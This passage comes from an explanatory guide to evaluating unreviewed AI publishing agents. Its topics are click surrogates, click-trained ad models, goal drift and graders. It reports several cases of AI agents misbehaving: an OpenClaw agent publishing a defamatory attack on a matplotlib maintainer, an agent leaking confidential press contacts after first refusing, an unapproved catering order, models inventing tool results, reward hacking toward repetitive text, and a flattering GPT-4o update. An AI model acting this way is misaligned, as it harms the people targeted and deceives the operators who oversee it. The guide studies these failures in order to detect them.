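For the posts, she can't take the same shortcut of comparing return rates among buyers only. One style may have attracted bargain hunters and the other serious climbers, so the two groups of buyers may have differed from the start.

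### When clicks can stand in for purchases

A surrogate outcome is an early measure that stands in for a later one. Clicks are a valid surrogate for second purchases if the style of a post affects second purchases only by changing who clicks. Among people who clicked, those who saw either style must be equally likely to buy twice, and the same must hold among people who didn't click. Under that condition,

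change in second purchases = (rate among clickers − rate among others) × change in click rate

where all three terms are shares of people. If all 15 second purchases come from the 2,000 clickers, the rate is 0.75% among clickers and zero among everyone else. Another 200 clicks a week should then bring 1.5 more second purchases. The 0.75% comes from past posts, so the calculation also assumes that the rate hasn't changed.

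Now suppose the agent writes "We're closing our doors", and clicks rise to 3,000. The formula predicts 22 or 23 second purchases. But the extra thousand visitors leave when they learn that the shop is closing for only one Sunday to count its stock. Second purchases stay at 15, or fall if some regular customers feel tricked. The condition can also fail the other way. A post that gives the price and the sizes in stock may get fewer clicks but lose no sales, because the people who no longer click wouldn't have bought anything.

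The best way to check whether clicks can stand in for a later outcome, such as second purchases, is to look at past experiments where both are known. If the version with more clicks usually also produced more second purchases, clicks are a reasonable surrogate for similar changes in future. People who click more may also buy more simply because they like the shop, so a correlation across customers isn't enough. A small shop can't run dozens of four-year experiments, so it depends on evidence from companies with far more traffic.

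### Meta's trial of AdLlama

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests variations on text an advertiser has written. Even with its enormous audience, Meta trained the model on clicks because purchases are so sparse that their rate is much noisier. The researchers, all Meta employees when they did the work, call the click-through rate a proxy for the true goal of purchases.

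The training data came from advertisers who had tested several hand-written texts in otherwise identical ads. The researchers kept English texts with at least 2,000 views each, formed about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the better one. They trained a reward model to score the better text higher. Then they used reinforcement learning to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write texts that maximised

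predicted click score − β × KL divergence − α × length

Besides the usual KL penalty, the researchers penalised length because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

The reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, against 50% for guessing. Some of its errors come from noise in the labels. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and 2,000 people see each one. The better text will come out ahead only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect model would match the label on only about 64% of such pairs. Meta's testing tool also optimised delivery as results came in, so it may have shown the two texts to different sorts of people, and the reward model would have learned from that difference too.

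During training, the predicted score kept rising after the texts started becoming irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers therefore chose among saved versions of the model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human preferences.

The trial ran from February 16 to April 25, 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave 17,217 advertisers AdLlama and the other 17,632 a model trained to imitate well-written ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate.

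The unadjusted click-through rates were 3.44% and 3.04%, a relative difference of 13%. The lower estimate adjusts for factors including advertisers' past performance, budget and industry. AdLlama's advertisers got more clicks with no detectable change in views, while the extra clicks in Amazon's live test came mostly from extra views.

The trial is good evidence that training on past clicks can produce more clicks, but it doesn't establish that advertisers sold more, because Jiang and colleagues report no sales figures. If the surrogate condition held, sales would rise in proportion to clicks. Training on clicks makes that condition less safe to assume, because the model learns whatever wording attracts a click, whether or not the person is interested in buying. The trial also compared AdLlama with another AI model, so it can't show whether AdLlama beats a competent person.

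The bigger limitation for a publishing agent is that advertisers reviewed the output. They could edit the suggestions, choose which to run, or ignore them all. If AdLlama invented a discount and the advertiser noticed, the trial's audience never saw it. The 6.7% therefore measures the model and its reviewers together. The shop's agent has no reviewer. If it were trained the same way, it might get more clicks than AdLlama did, partly by publishing lines an advertiser would have deleted.

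Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations for about the same number of ads, averaging 19.9 compared with 16.8. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, which seems reasonable. But Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, and a longer list gives it more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the number of variations rather than their quality.

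The trial didn't measure brand fit or false claims. The researchers mention that later versions could balance performance against keeping to an advertiser's tone.

### Titles trained on live clicks at Alibaba

AdLlama learned from old ads written by people. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), most of them at Alibaba, instead trained a model on the clicks its own product titles had received in ads on a large shopping platform. A model wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products, and the platform showed them alongside the existing human-written title for two weeks, using 5% of its traffic.

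Whenever a new title got a higher click-through rate than the human one, the two became a training pair. Many of these wins were due to chance, because most products had few views. Models trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500. One early model, trained on 50,000 pairs without correction for this noise, beat the human title on 42.1% of products.

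The researchers addressed this by running the same test twice, on two separate shares of traffic. A pair got full weight in training if the new title won both times and half weight otherwise. Pairs with a larger lead also got more weight. An operator with enough readers can easily do the same, since a duplicate test needs no human labels.

In a two-week test on a million other products, the trained model's titles got 4.76% more clicks per view than the human ones. Titles from the same underlying model with a simple prompt and without that training got 9.83% fewer. The platform then adopted the trained model across its traffic, where the reported gain was 1.11%.

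| | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Variations on an advertiser's own text | Product titles |
| Compared with | Another AI model | Human-written titles |
| Human approval | Advertisers chose what to run | None described |
| Click-through rate | +6.7% over ten weeks | +4.76% in a two-week test, +1.11% at full traffic |
| Later outcome | None reported | Revenue per thousand views, +1.02% |

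The main text doesn't explain why the gain shrank by three-quarters, and it gives no margin of error for either figure. The larger rollout covered several kinds of ad placement, so the products and audiences may have differed. It's also unclear what the new titles were compared with once they went to all the traffic. If nobody still saw the human titles, other changes on the platform could have affected the result. An operator should expect a short trial to overstate later gains, and should keep a group on the old method after the launch.

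Revenue is the only outcome beyond clicks in either study. Revenue per click barely changed (1.0102 / 1.0111 is a fall of about 0.1%). If the platform charges advertisers for each click, its revenue rises with clicks even when nobody buys, so this stability would not show that the additional clicks were worth as much as the old ones. Evidence about sales would have to come from the merchants.

The human-written titles were also fairly easy to improve on. Chen and colleagues describe them as informative but stuffed with keywords. The shop's owner writes short, readable posts, so an agent trained this way would probably improve hers by less.

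### What people click on and what they want

Near the end of the chain, the owner wants people to be glad they follow the shop, and clicks can be a poor measure of that. The best field evidence comes from social networks, which rank posts by predicted engagement (clicks, replies, time spent and similar behaviour).

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking with 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and rated each one, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

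The ranking's choices scored slightly higher on that question (by 0.06 standard deviations), but among political tweets they scored 0.18 lower. Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards people's political opponents (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a plain chronological feed. So the ranking increased time on the site while showing people political tweets that they said they wanted less.

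Across all tweets, engagement and stated preference agreed only slightly. The shop might find that clicks are a fair guide to what customers think of posts about socks but a bad one for posts about accidents. It would miss this difference if it looked only at the average.

The audit measured short-term reactions at one point in time. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated about twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling past them.

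Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues built an alternative feed from the ten tweets that each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed had much less of it and didn't become more one-sided. Customers of the outdoor shop might similarly ask for more posts about how tough hikers are and fewer reminders to replace old harnesses, but the owner would be right to keep sending the reminders.

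In a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed this gap on ranking that put engagement ahead of quality. When they assembled a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed did and found the result more satisfying. The researchers deliberately excluded people who showed no gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

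The largest recent experiment ran for much longer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people in the United States for up to six months around the 2024 election. Each person was randomly assigned to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives designed to reduce hostility or add reliable news.

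On average, the five alternatives reduced a measure of political hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly under two of the alternatives.

Someone at X who tracked only time spent would have called the change a success and missed both the drop in hostility and the worse experiences. The experiment shows that one change can move time spent, reported experience and social effects in different directions. The reported experience scores cover all three platforms together, so they don't prove that X in particular became less pleasant. The experiment also didn't test a feed ranked by what people say they want.

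The study also gives an idea of how many participants a long experiment can lose. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the final survey had 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed. They cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. If readers take as long to adjust to a new style of advertising, Meta's ten-week trial ended too early to measure the lasting effect.

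The shop can easily add one question to any A/B test, placed under a random share of emails, asking whether the customer wants more emails like that one. If a new style raises clicks but lowers the share of people who answer yes, the owner gets a warning well before customers make second purchases.

### Agents that run for weeks

The experiments so far compared models or rankings that stayed much the same throughout. A publishing agent may change as it works, because it reads its own results, keeps notes and uses both to plan the next week's posts. An agent tested in March may therefore behave rather differently by September.

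Benchmarks for social media agents mostly test shorter tasks. *SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models, equipped with eight tools for searching and analysing posts, on 17,869 questions from eight tasks, including detecting news events, spotting misinformation, predicting how a particular user would react to a post, and recommending content. These skills are useful for choosing a subject and an audience, but none of the tasks has the agent publish anything or pursue an operator's goal over several weeks.

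Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 54.33 out of 100. Qwen 3 32B scored 53.98, but it had helped produce the reference answers for four of the tasks, which may have raised its score. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

The gap between finishing a task and getting it right is likely to matter for longer. DeepSeek V3 completed 98.6% of the questions but scored 51.37 on average. An owner whose weekly report lists "1,000 posts scheduled, 1,000 published" knows that the agent finished its work but not whether the posts were any good.

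Xue and colleagues also tested whether models pretend to have an answer when a tool breaks, by replacing the tools' responses with error messages in 100 event-detection questions. DeepSeek V3 made up results in 13% of cases and Kimi K2 in 7%. A made-up result in a single question produces one wrong answer, but in a long run, an agent that can't open the sales dashboard might invent a figure, write it in its notes and plan from it for months. If the dashboard failed once a week and the agent invented a figure in 7% of those failures, it would have an 85% chance of inventing at least one within 26 weeks.

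### When every post serves the goal and the run does not

In goal drift, an agent's behaviour gradually moves away from the goal its operator set. It can happen even if no single post is bad, because the goal may depend on the mix of posts or on how they affect one another.

Suppose the agent aims 700 of the shop's 1,000 posts in its first week at people who have never bought anything. Existing customers click more, so each week the agent switches 3% of the remaining newcomer posts to existing customers. After 26 weeks, only 317 posts are for newcomers, although the owner's goal is still to win new customers. Every grader is right to accept a post that reminds existing customers to re-proof an old jacket, because it is true, useful and in the shop's voice.

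The change is also too slow to notice from week to week. In a random sample of fifty posts, an auditor would expect 35 to be for newcomers in the first week, 34 in the second and 16 after six months. The owner should compare each week with a fixed starting point as well as with the week before. If the log records each post's audience, she can count all 1,000 posts instead of sampling.

Posts can also reduce one another's sales. Suppose a full-price post for the £45 stove sells 25 in a week, and a post offering 20% off sells 40. The discount post wins a one-week A/B test because it brings in £1,440 compared with £1,125. But 12 of its 15 extra buyers would have paid full price within two months. Over that period, the full-price post brings in £1,665 from 37 sales, compared with £1,440 from the discount post.

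If the agent trusts the one-week test, it will offer the discount again. Customers learn to wait for the next one, full-price sales fall, and the following test makes the discount look even better. The shop loses money over the year, even though each decision follows correctly from the latest experiment.

To detect the effects of one post on the next, the owner has to randomise whole strategies instead of single posts. She could let the agent run freely in half of her sales regions and keep a simpler schedule in the others for six months, then compare revenue and second purchases. With few regions, she would detect only large differences, and some customers would see posts meant for another region.

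The owner can look for drift more directly by starting a fresh copy of the agent with her original instructions and the current sales data. If the fresh copy would aim 70% of posts at newcomers and the running agent aims 32%, something in the running agent's notes or recent history has probably changed its behaviour. The change may not be a fault, since an agent can learn over six months that newcomers ignore posts in August. She has to read the notes to tell whether the agent learned something about her customers or slowly adopted a different goal.

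## What went wrong in systems that published unreviewed

In the experiments described so far, researchers looked for faults they had chosen in advance. Case reports start with something published that somebody objected to, so they can include faults nobody had thought to test for. But they have many gaps, because operators rarely publish their logs.

The judgements below about which graders could have caught each fault are inferences from published descriptions and have not been tested. Hindsight makes such inferences seem more reliable than they are. For example, a rule against naming people looks obvious after an agent has attacked a named person, but if a tenth of the outdoor shop's posts name somebody, such as a photographer or a mountain guide, the rule would hold back 100 posts a week, which would take more than three hours to read.

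### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make it faster. The account presented itself as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal. The project requires every contribution of new code to involve a person who understands the change, and Shambaugh had written up the task as practice for newcomers.

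The account then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces his first description of the post, with extracts. The post accused him of prejudice, blamed his decision on insecurity and used his past contributions to call him a hypocrite. According to Shambaugh, it also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The account later apologised but left the attack online.

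Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, notes that the agent replied to the closed proposal with a link to its post, so Shambaugh didn't have to search for it. By Shambaugh's informal estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

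The operator said nobody read the post before it went out. The operator had told the agent to blog about its work so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. They were therefore supervising the agent through a public website, and could read each entry only once it was public.

An LLM judge with a rubric on harassment would probably have rejected the post, since the insults are plain in the text. A rule that held back posts about named individuals would also have stopped it. A claim checker that rejects unsupported claims would have blocked it, but one that looks only for contradictions might have passed much of it. Shambaugh did close the proposal because an AI agent had submitted it without a person, so that part of the complaint was accurate, and no document can confirm or refute a claim that he felt insecure. A permissions check would have passed the post, because the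 operator had told the agent to write a blog and answer comments.

A brand-fit judge might have scored the attack well. An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a file called SOUL.md, which it reads at the start of each session and can edit. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reprints this agent's file, which the operator later released. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, never back down when it is right and champion free speech. Its "only real rule" forbids being obnoxious or leaking private information and allows everything else. A judge that used the rest of the file as its rubric would have rated the attack as very much in character.

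### How far a person steered the agent

The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. They said they ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and rotated between models from different companies. When the agent told them about a comment, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally. They didn't explain why they left it running for another six days.

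Shambaugh weighs three explanations and puts odds on them.

| Explanation | His odds | Some of the evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack on its own | 75% | Long, error-filled posts came faster than a person could research them, and the operator's own writing looks quite different |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout and waited six days to come forward |
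| A person posed as an agent | 5% | This type of attack had not happened before, and people are known to pose as AI agents elsewhere |

Under the first explanation, the operator may have written a combative SOUL.md, or the agent may have edited the file until it became combative. Some lines contain very human spelling mistakes, while others read like machine text. The operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech had appeared.

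The most striking evidence is the account's activity record. In a later post, which the AI Incident Database also reproduces, Shambaugh shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in. This is strong evidence against a person typing everything by hand, but it does little to separate the first two explanations, because an agent that had received a single instruction to retaliate would have been just as active afterward. Shambaugh considers autonomy nearly four times as likely as direction, but that estimate has to rest on other evidence.

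The other evidence is weaker. An operator who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", almost certainly a slip for "did not", since the statements around it are denials. The agent commented that its operator gave guidance only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself. The apology and the lack of further attacks, however, fit poorly with deliberate trolling and are perhaps the best evidence for Shambaugh's ranking.

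The messages between the operator and the agent, and dated versions of SOUL.md, could settle much of this. Shambaugh has only the record of the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown and describes everyone's role as alleged.

He argues that whether someone ordered the attack matters less than people think, because harassment that takes little effort is dangerous either way. He is right about harm, which is the same for the target in every case. But for goal alignment, it matters a great deal whether the operator wanted the attack. If the operator wanted only bug fixes, the attack was a failure by the operator's own standard, and a suite built to that standard should have caught it. If the operator wanted the attack, the agent did as it was told, and only a check outside the operator's control, such as one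 by the company hosting the blog, could have stopped the post.

### Why timing and text do not identify the author

To support the third explanation, Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study as estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the study he cites, classified accounts by the timing of their posts, and its 54% figure is a share of accounts, not of activity.

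Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw and wake on a schedule, at least four hours apart, to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, while a person prompting it would disturb the rhythm. The measure is

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li treats a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% showed signs of autonomy, 54.8% showed signs of human influence and 29.9% fell in between. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

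The measure has a problem even in theory, because an agent doesn't post at every check. If it posts with probability p at each check, independently of earlier checks, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its checks with no human help would score 0.71 and be classed as unclear. To be classed as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks.

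A larger problem is the outage that took Moltbook offline from January 31 to February 3, after a security breach. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, though the times given in the study are nearly 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours from January 28 to February 10, except during the outage, would score about 1.6 and count as human-influenced if the calculation included that one long gap. Even with a 44-hour gap, it would score slightly above 1. This might help explain why the share of autonomous accounts was only 9.2% in a window that included the outage and 47.9% in the days after it.

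Li uses the outage to validate the method. Every account had to log in again afterwards, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li infers that accounts with an attentive owner came back first. But Li also explains the 47.9% by saying that agents on a schedule needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. These explanations contradict each other, and there are no posts of known origin to test either one.

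The study's best-known claim is that none of six viral themes, including a mock religion and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account. Only four of the six originating accounts could be classified by their timing. Even if themes had started at random among the classifiable accounts, there would have been a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of the four was in the autonomous group. Li also cites the sharp decline of some themes after the outage. This is suggestive, but themes can lose popularity for other reasons.

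The text of a post didn't help show who wrote it either, because promotional language and similar markers had no significant association with timing. The account name also proved little, since the security breach had exposed a way for people to post as any agent. Li's doubts about the viral posts may well be justified, because owners had the means and the motive to write them. But on Moltbook and in the matplotlib case, a regular posting rhythm shows only that a schedule is running, not who chose the words.

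### A publicity agent and its press contacts

In March 2026 a reporter at Semafor received a pitch from Gaskell, an agent that ran on OpenClaw and one of Anthropic's models, for a technology networking event organised by seven agents overseen by three people. When the reporter tested it, Gaskell admitted that it had offered the same "exclusive" to other journalists. It refused to name them, saying media lists were confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, it supplied the journalists' names and some of its correspondence with them.

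The logs also showed that another agent had ordered £1,426 of catering without approval and lost its email access as a result. The student behind the project said the agents don't know the difference between public and private conversation.

Each fault would have needed a different check. A simple rule could have compared outgoing emails with the contact list and stopped any that named one journalist to another. The false exclusive is harder to catch because each pitch looks ordinary on its own, so a grader would have had to compare the pitches. Only a check on the agent's actions, such as a spending limit, would have stopped the catering order.

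Gaskell politely refused a direct request for the list but disclosed the same information when the reporter asked for it under another name. A tester who stopped at the refusal would have recorded a pass, so a test for leaks needs several versions of each request. The reporter was deliberately probing, though, and an ordinary recipient might never have asked for the logs.

### Warnings before launch

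The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast" in December 2025 even though most of the scripts it tested had failed. The product turns the newspaper's reporting into AI-generated audio programmes based on each listener's choice of topics and hosts. Semafor's *‘Iterate through’* reports that testers marked scripts as publishable or not in three rounds before the launch, and that between 68% and 84% failed.

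The testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures overstate the share of bad scripts, but a large share were probably still bad. Suppose the testers caught every bad script but also failed 30% of the good ones. A failure rate of 68% would then mean that (0.68 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 54%, of the scripts were bad. For only 10% to be bad, the testers would have had to fail nearly two-thirds of the good scripts. The figures don't show how serious the faults were, because a script could fail for a mispronounced name or an invented quotation.

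The Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts reached listeners with errors and fictional quotations. Semafor's list, quoted in Slashdot's *Washington Post's AI-Generated Podcasts Rife With Errors, Fictional Quotes* (2025), also includes misattributed quotations and a source's opinion presented as the newspaper's own position. The Post's head of standards called the errors "frustrating" in the week of the launch (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*). The newspaper's defence was that the product was still in beta and that digital products develop this way (TheWrap, *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*), but the beta label does little to help a listener who hears a politician say something she never said.

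A rule that searched the original article for each quotation could have caught most of the invented ones. An LLM judge given the article might have flagged an opinion attributed to the wrong party. Catching a mispronunciation requires a grader that checks the audio, because the error doesn't appear in the script.

The quotation check would also have helped Ars Technica, a technology news site that covered the matplotlib case using quotations Shambaugh never wrote. The site admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article. Shambaugh guesses that an AI tool couldn't open his blog, which blocks automated readers, and made up plausible quotations instead. A human reporter was responsible for the article, but evidently nobody compared the quotations with the source.

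OpenAI ignored a different kind of warning when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update did well in quantitative tests, but some of OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about how the model behaved. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Although ChatGPT's replies are not marketing posts, they also reach users without human review. The testers had noticed something that the quantitative tests didn't measure, and a rubric for flattery would probably have turned their unease into a score. Both OpenAI and the Post launched despite objections from human testers, though only the Post had a bad score.

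### Advertisements changed after approval

True Classic, a men's clothing company, usually aims its Meta ads at men aged 30 to 45. In 2025 Meta's software replaced one of its ads with an AI-generated picture of a cheerful grandmother in an armchair. According to Briefly's *Meta's AI tools are going rogue*, which quotes Business Insider, the ad ran for three days until customers told the company about it.

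A check before submission would have missed the grandmother, because Meta's software made that picture after True Classic had submitted its own. The company could have caught it only by auditing the ads that were running. An image model could almost certainly have detected that the grandmother didn't match True Classic's other ads, and a daily audit would have cut the three days to one at most.

Later complaints describe similar changes. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* reports that Meta's tool suggested an image for a pyjama brand that turned a pyjama dress into a shirt and trousers. The tool also recommended ads centred on men for a women-only networking group. Comparing the image with the product catalogue would have exposed the first error, but catching the second required knowing who could join the group. A consultant looked at these recommendations,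 so they are evidence of what the tool produces, not of what it published without review.

Switching the tool off may not be enough. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* reports that several agencies described a bug that turned AI settings back on. One executive said it had affected most of their 15 clients on Meta, according to EMARKETER. Meta says millions of advertisers find the tools valuable, which can be true even if thousands have had an ad like the grandmother one. A grader that checks text or images won't detect a changed setting, but the outdoor shop could save a copy of its settings and compare it with the live ones each morning.

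### Changed instructions and forbidden posts

Operators can also introduce faults when they change an agent's instructions. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X after such a change. Grok answers users in public without a person approving each reply. Even a basic hate speech classifier would probably have caught the most explicit posts. Running a fixed set of provocative questions before and after the change might have caught the problem before anyone on X saw it. Grades from the previous week would not have helped, because they described an agent with different instructions.

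In July 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. The fault was the posting itself, not necessarily anything in the text. As with the stove advertisement on the rescue charity's account, a grader would have needed to see the agent's tool calls to find the fault. To prevent the post, the grader would have had to check the call before it went through.

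### What case reports cannot show

Someone noticed every one of these faults. The matplotlib agent sent its target a link, True Classic's customers complained, and journalists obtained the Post's internal test results. A false claim about a tent's waterproofing, in a post that 300 people scroll past, has nobody like that to report it. The number of known cases depends on three quantities:

reported faults = artifacts published × share with a fault × share of faults reported

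Usually only the left side, the number of reports, is known. Five reports in a year could mean that one artifact in 20,000 was faulty, if agents published ten million and people reported one fault in 100. They could also mean that one in 20 was faulty, if agents published one million and people reported one fault in 10,000. For the same reason, a rise in reports during 2026 could mean that agents were behaving worse, that more people were using them, or that more journalists were looking for faults.

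The reports are also a poor sample of the faults. Editors prefer stories about a defamed volunteer or a grandmother in a menswear ad to ones about common, minor errors in product descriptions. Whether a fault is reported also depends on the victim. Shambaugh already knew how OpenClaw worked, recognised at once that he was dealing with an AI agent and had hours to spare that day to write a reply. Someone without those advantages might have said nothing, and the database would have had no incident to record. Counting reports would also exaggerate this incident, because the database lists six for it, at least four of them Shambaugh's own posts.

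The shop's complaints inbox has the same weakness. If readers report one false claim in fifty, the agent could publish ten false claims in a month with an 82% chance that nobody reports any of them.

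## How to assemble an evaluation suite

The shop's owner can't rely on complaints to find faults, so she has to build her own gate and audit. She starts with a brand guide, a harm policy and one sentence about winning repeat customers. None of these is ready for a grader to use. For example, "Talk like a friend who climbs" could justify accepting or rejecting almost any post.

### Writing testable statements

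Two informed people should usually agree on whether a post meets each statement. The owner can test a draft statement by writing one post that passes, one that fails and one that she finds hard to judge.

| | Brand fit | Goal alignment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The post gives any deadline once and doesn't otherwise hurry the reader | The post gives someone who has never bought from the shop a reason to visit | The post never suggests using a stove in a tent or other enclosed space |
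| Passes | "The Larch stove is £45 until Sunday." | "First winter camp? We'll help you choose a sleeping bag." | "Cook outside, well away from the tent." |
| Fails | "Hurry! £45 until Sunday. Don't miss out!" | "Time to re-proof the jacket you bought from us last year." | "Raining? Bring the Larch inside and put the kettle on." |
| Borderline | "£45 until Sunday. Nine left." | "Our repair bench fixes any brand of jacket." | "Breakfast without leaving your sleeping bag." |

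The borderline posts are the most useful because the owner has to decide on them. She might accept "Nine left" whenever the stock figure is true. She might accept the repair post for now and check later whether repair customers buy anything. The breakfast post should fail because a reader could easily picture a lit stove inside the tent. She therefore changes the wording from "suggests" to "suggests or implies". She gives each decision to the judge as an example.

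Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures, and including both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. Its web search tests needed questions that Claude should answer from memory, because without them a model that searched for everything would have scored well. Similarly, if every stove post in the shop's test set is dangerous, a judge that rejects any mention of stoves will grade all of them correctly.

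A clearly worded criterion can still test the wrong thing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes instructions for deliberately spoiling criteria. One method replaces the real requirement with a surface feature that is easy to fake. For example, a post can meet the criterion "The post mentions ventilation" and still recommend cooking in a tent. Another method repeats a criterion in different words, so one behaviour counts twice.

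A language model can write the first draft of the statements, but it may leave out what a specialist would add. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), researchers asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten ordinary users and five language models to write criteria for AI advice. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian set limits on sugar and minimums for fibre and protein, while one model wrote a criterion requiring a "detailed assessment" of added sugars. The ordinary users cared more about layout and plain language. The researchers used 2024 models and deliberately gave them minimal instructions, so current models may do better. The shop should still ask somebody who knows gas stoves to write the stove rules, and a customer to say whether the warnings make sense.

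### Labelling real posts

Next, three people independently label the same 100 real posts, giving a separate verdict on each statement. At two minutes a post, this takes ten hours in total. They then discuss every disagreement. If they read a statement differently, the owner rewrites it. If they disagree about a fact, someone looks it up. If they disagree about taste, the owner decides.

Disagreements with the judge can be just as useful. In the field study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts compared their assessments of a chatbot with an LLM judge's scores. The mismatches led the team to clarify its wording and adjust its scales.

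A developer at the company Comprend built an agent to check text against the brand guide. Lindgren explains in *We taught an AI our brand voice. Here's what we learned* that the agent applied the written guide, while the brand team used a feel for the voice that nobody had written down. He asked the team for three paragraphs showing the brand at its best and added them to the agent's instructions. By his account, the feedback then became more specific, although the agent and the team still disagreed about some texts.

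### Criteria drift

Criteria drift, a change in people's grading standards, can begin during labelling. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine practitioners build checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The practitioners had to grade the output to work out the criteria they needed for grading it. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

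Shankar and colleagues saw people's criteria drift in two ways. Some people added criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and some also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two practitioners first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most to be. One of them also admitted to giving bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier ones.

The study gave each practitioner at most 40 minutes with the tool and didn't track anyone using it in real work, so it can't show whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues suspect they don't, because people were adapting their criteria to the output in front of them.

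That adaptation is helpful for brand fit, because the owner may discover that she likes short jokes, but risky for harm, because she may stop noticing a careless attitude to avalanches after seeing it so often. She should let reading the posts change the brand criteria freely, but loosen a harm criterion only for a reason from outside the posts, such as new safety advice. She should also give each changed criterion a new version number and relabel the old posts the change affects. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for documenting LLM judges, includes questions about whether the developers changed the criteria after tuning the judge, and what made them stop.

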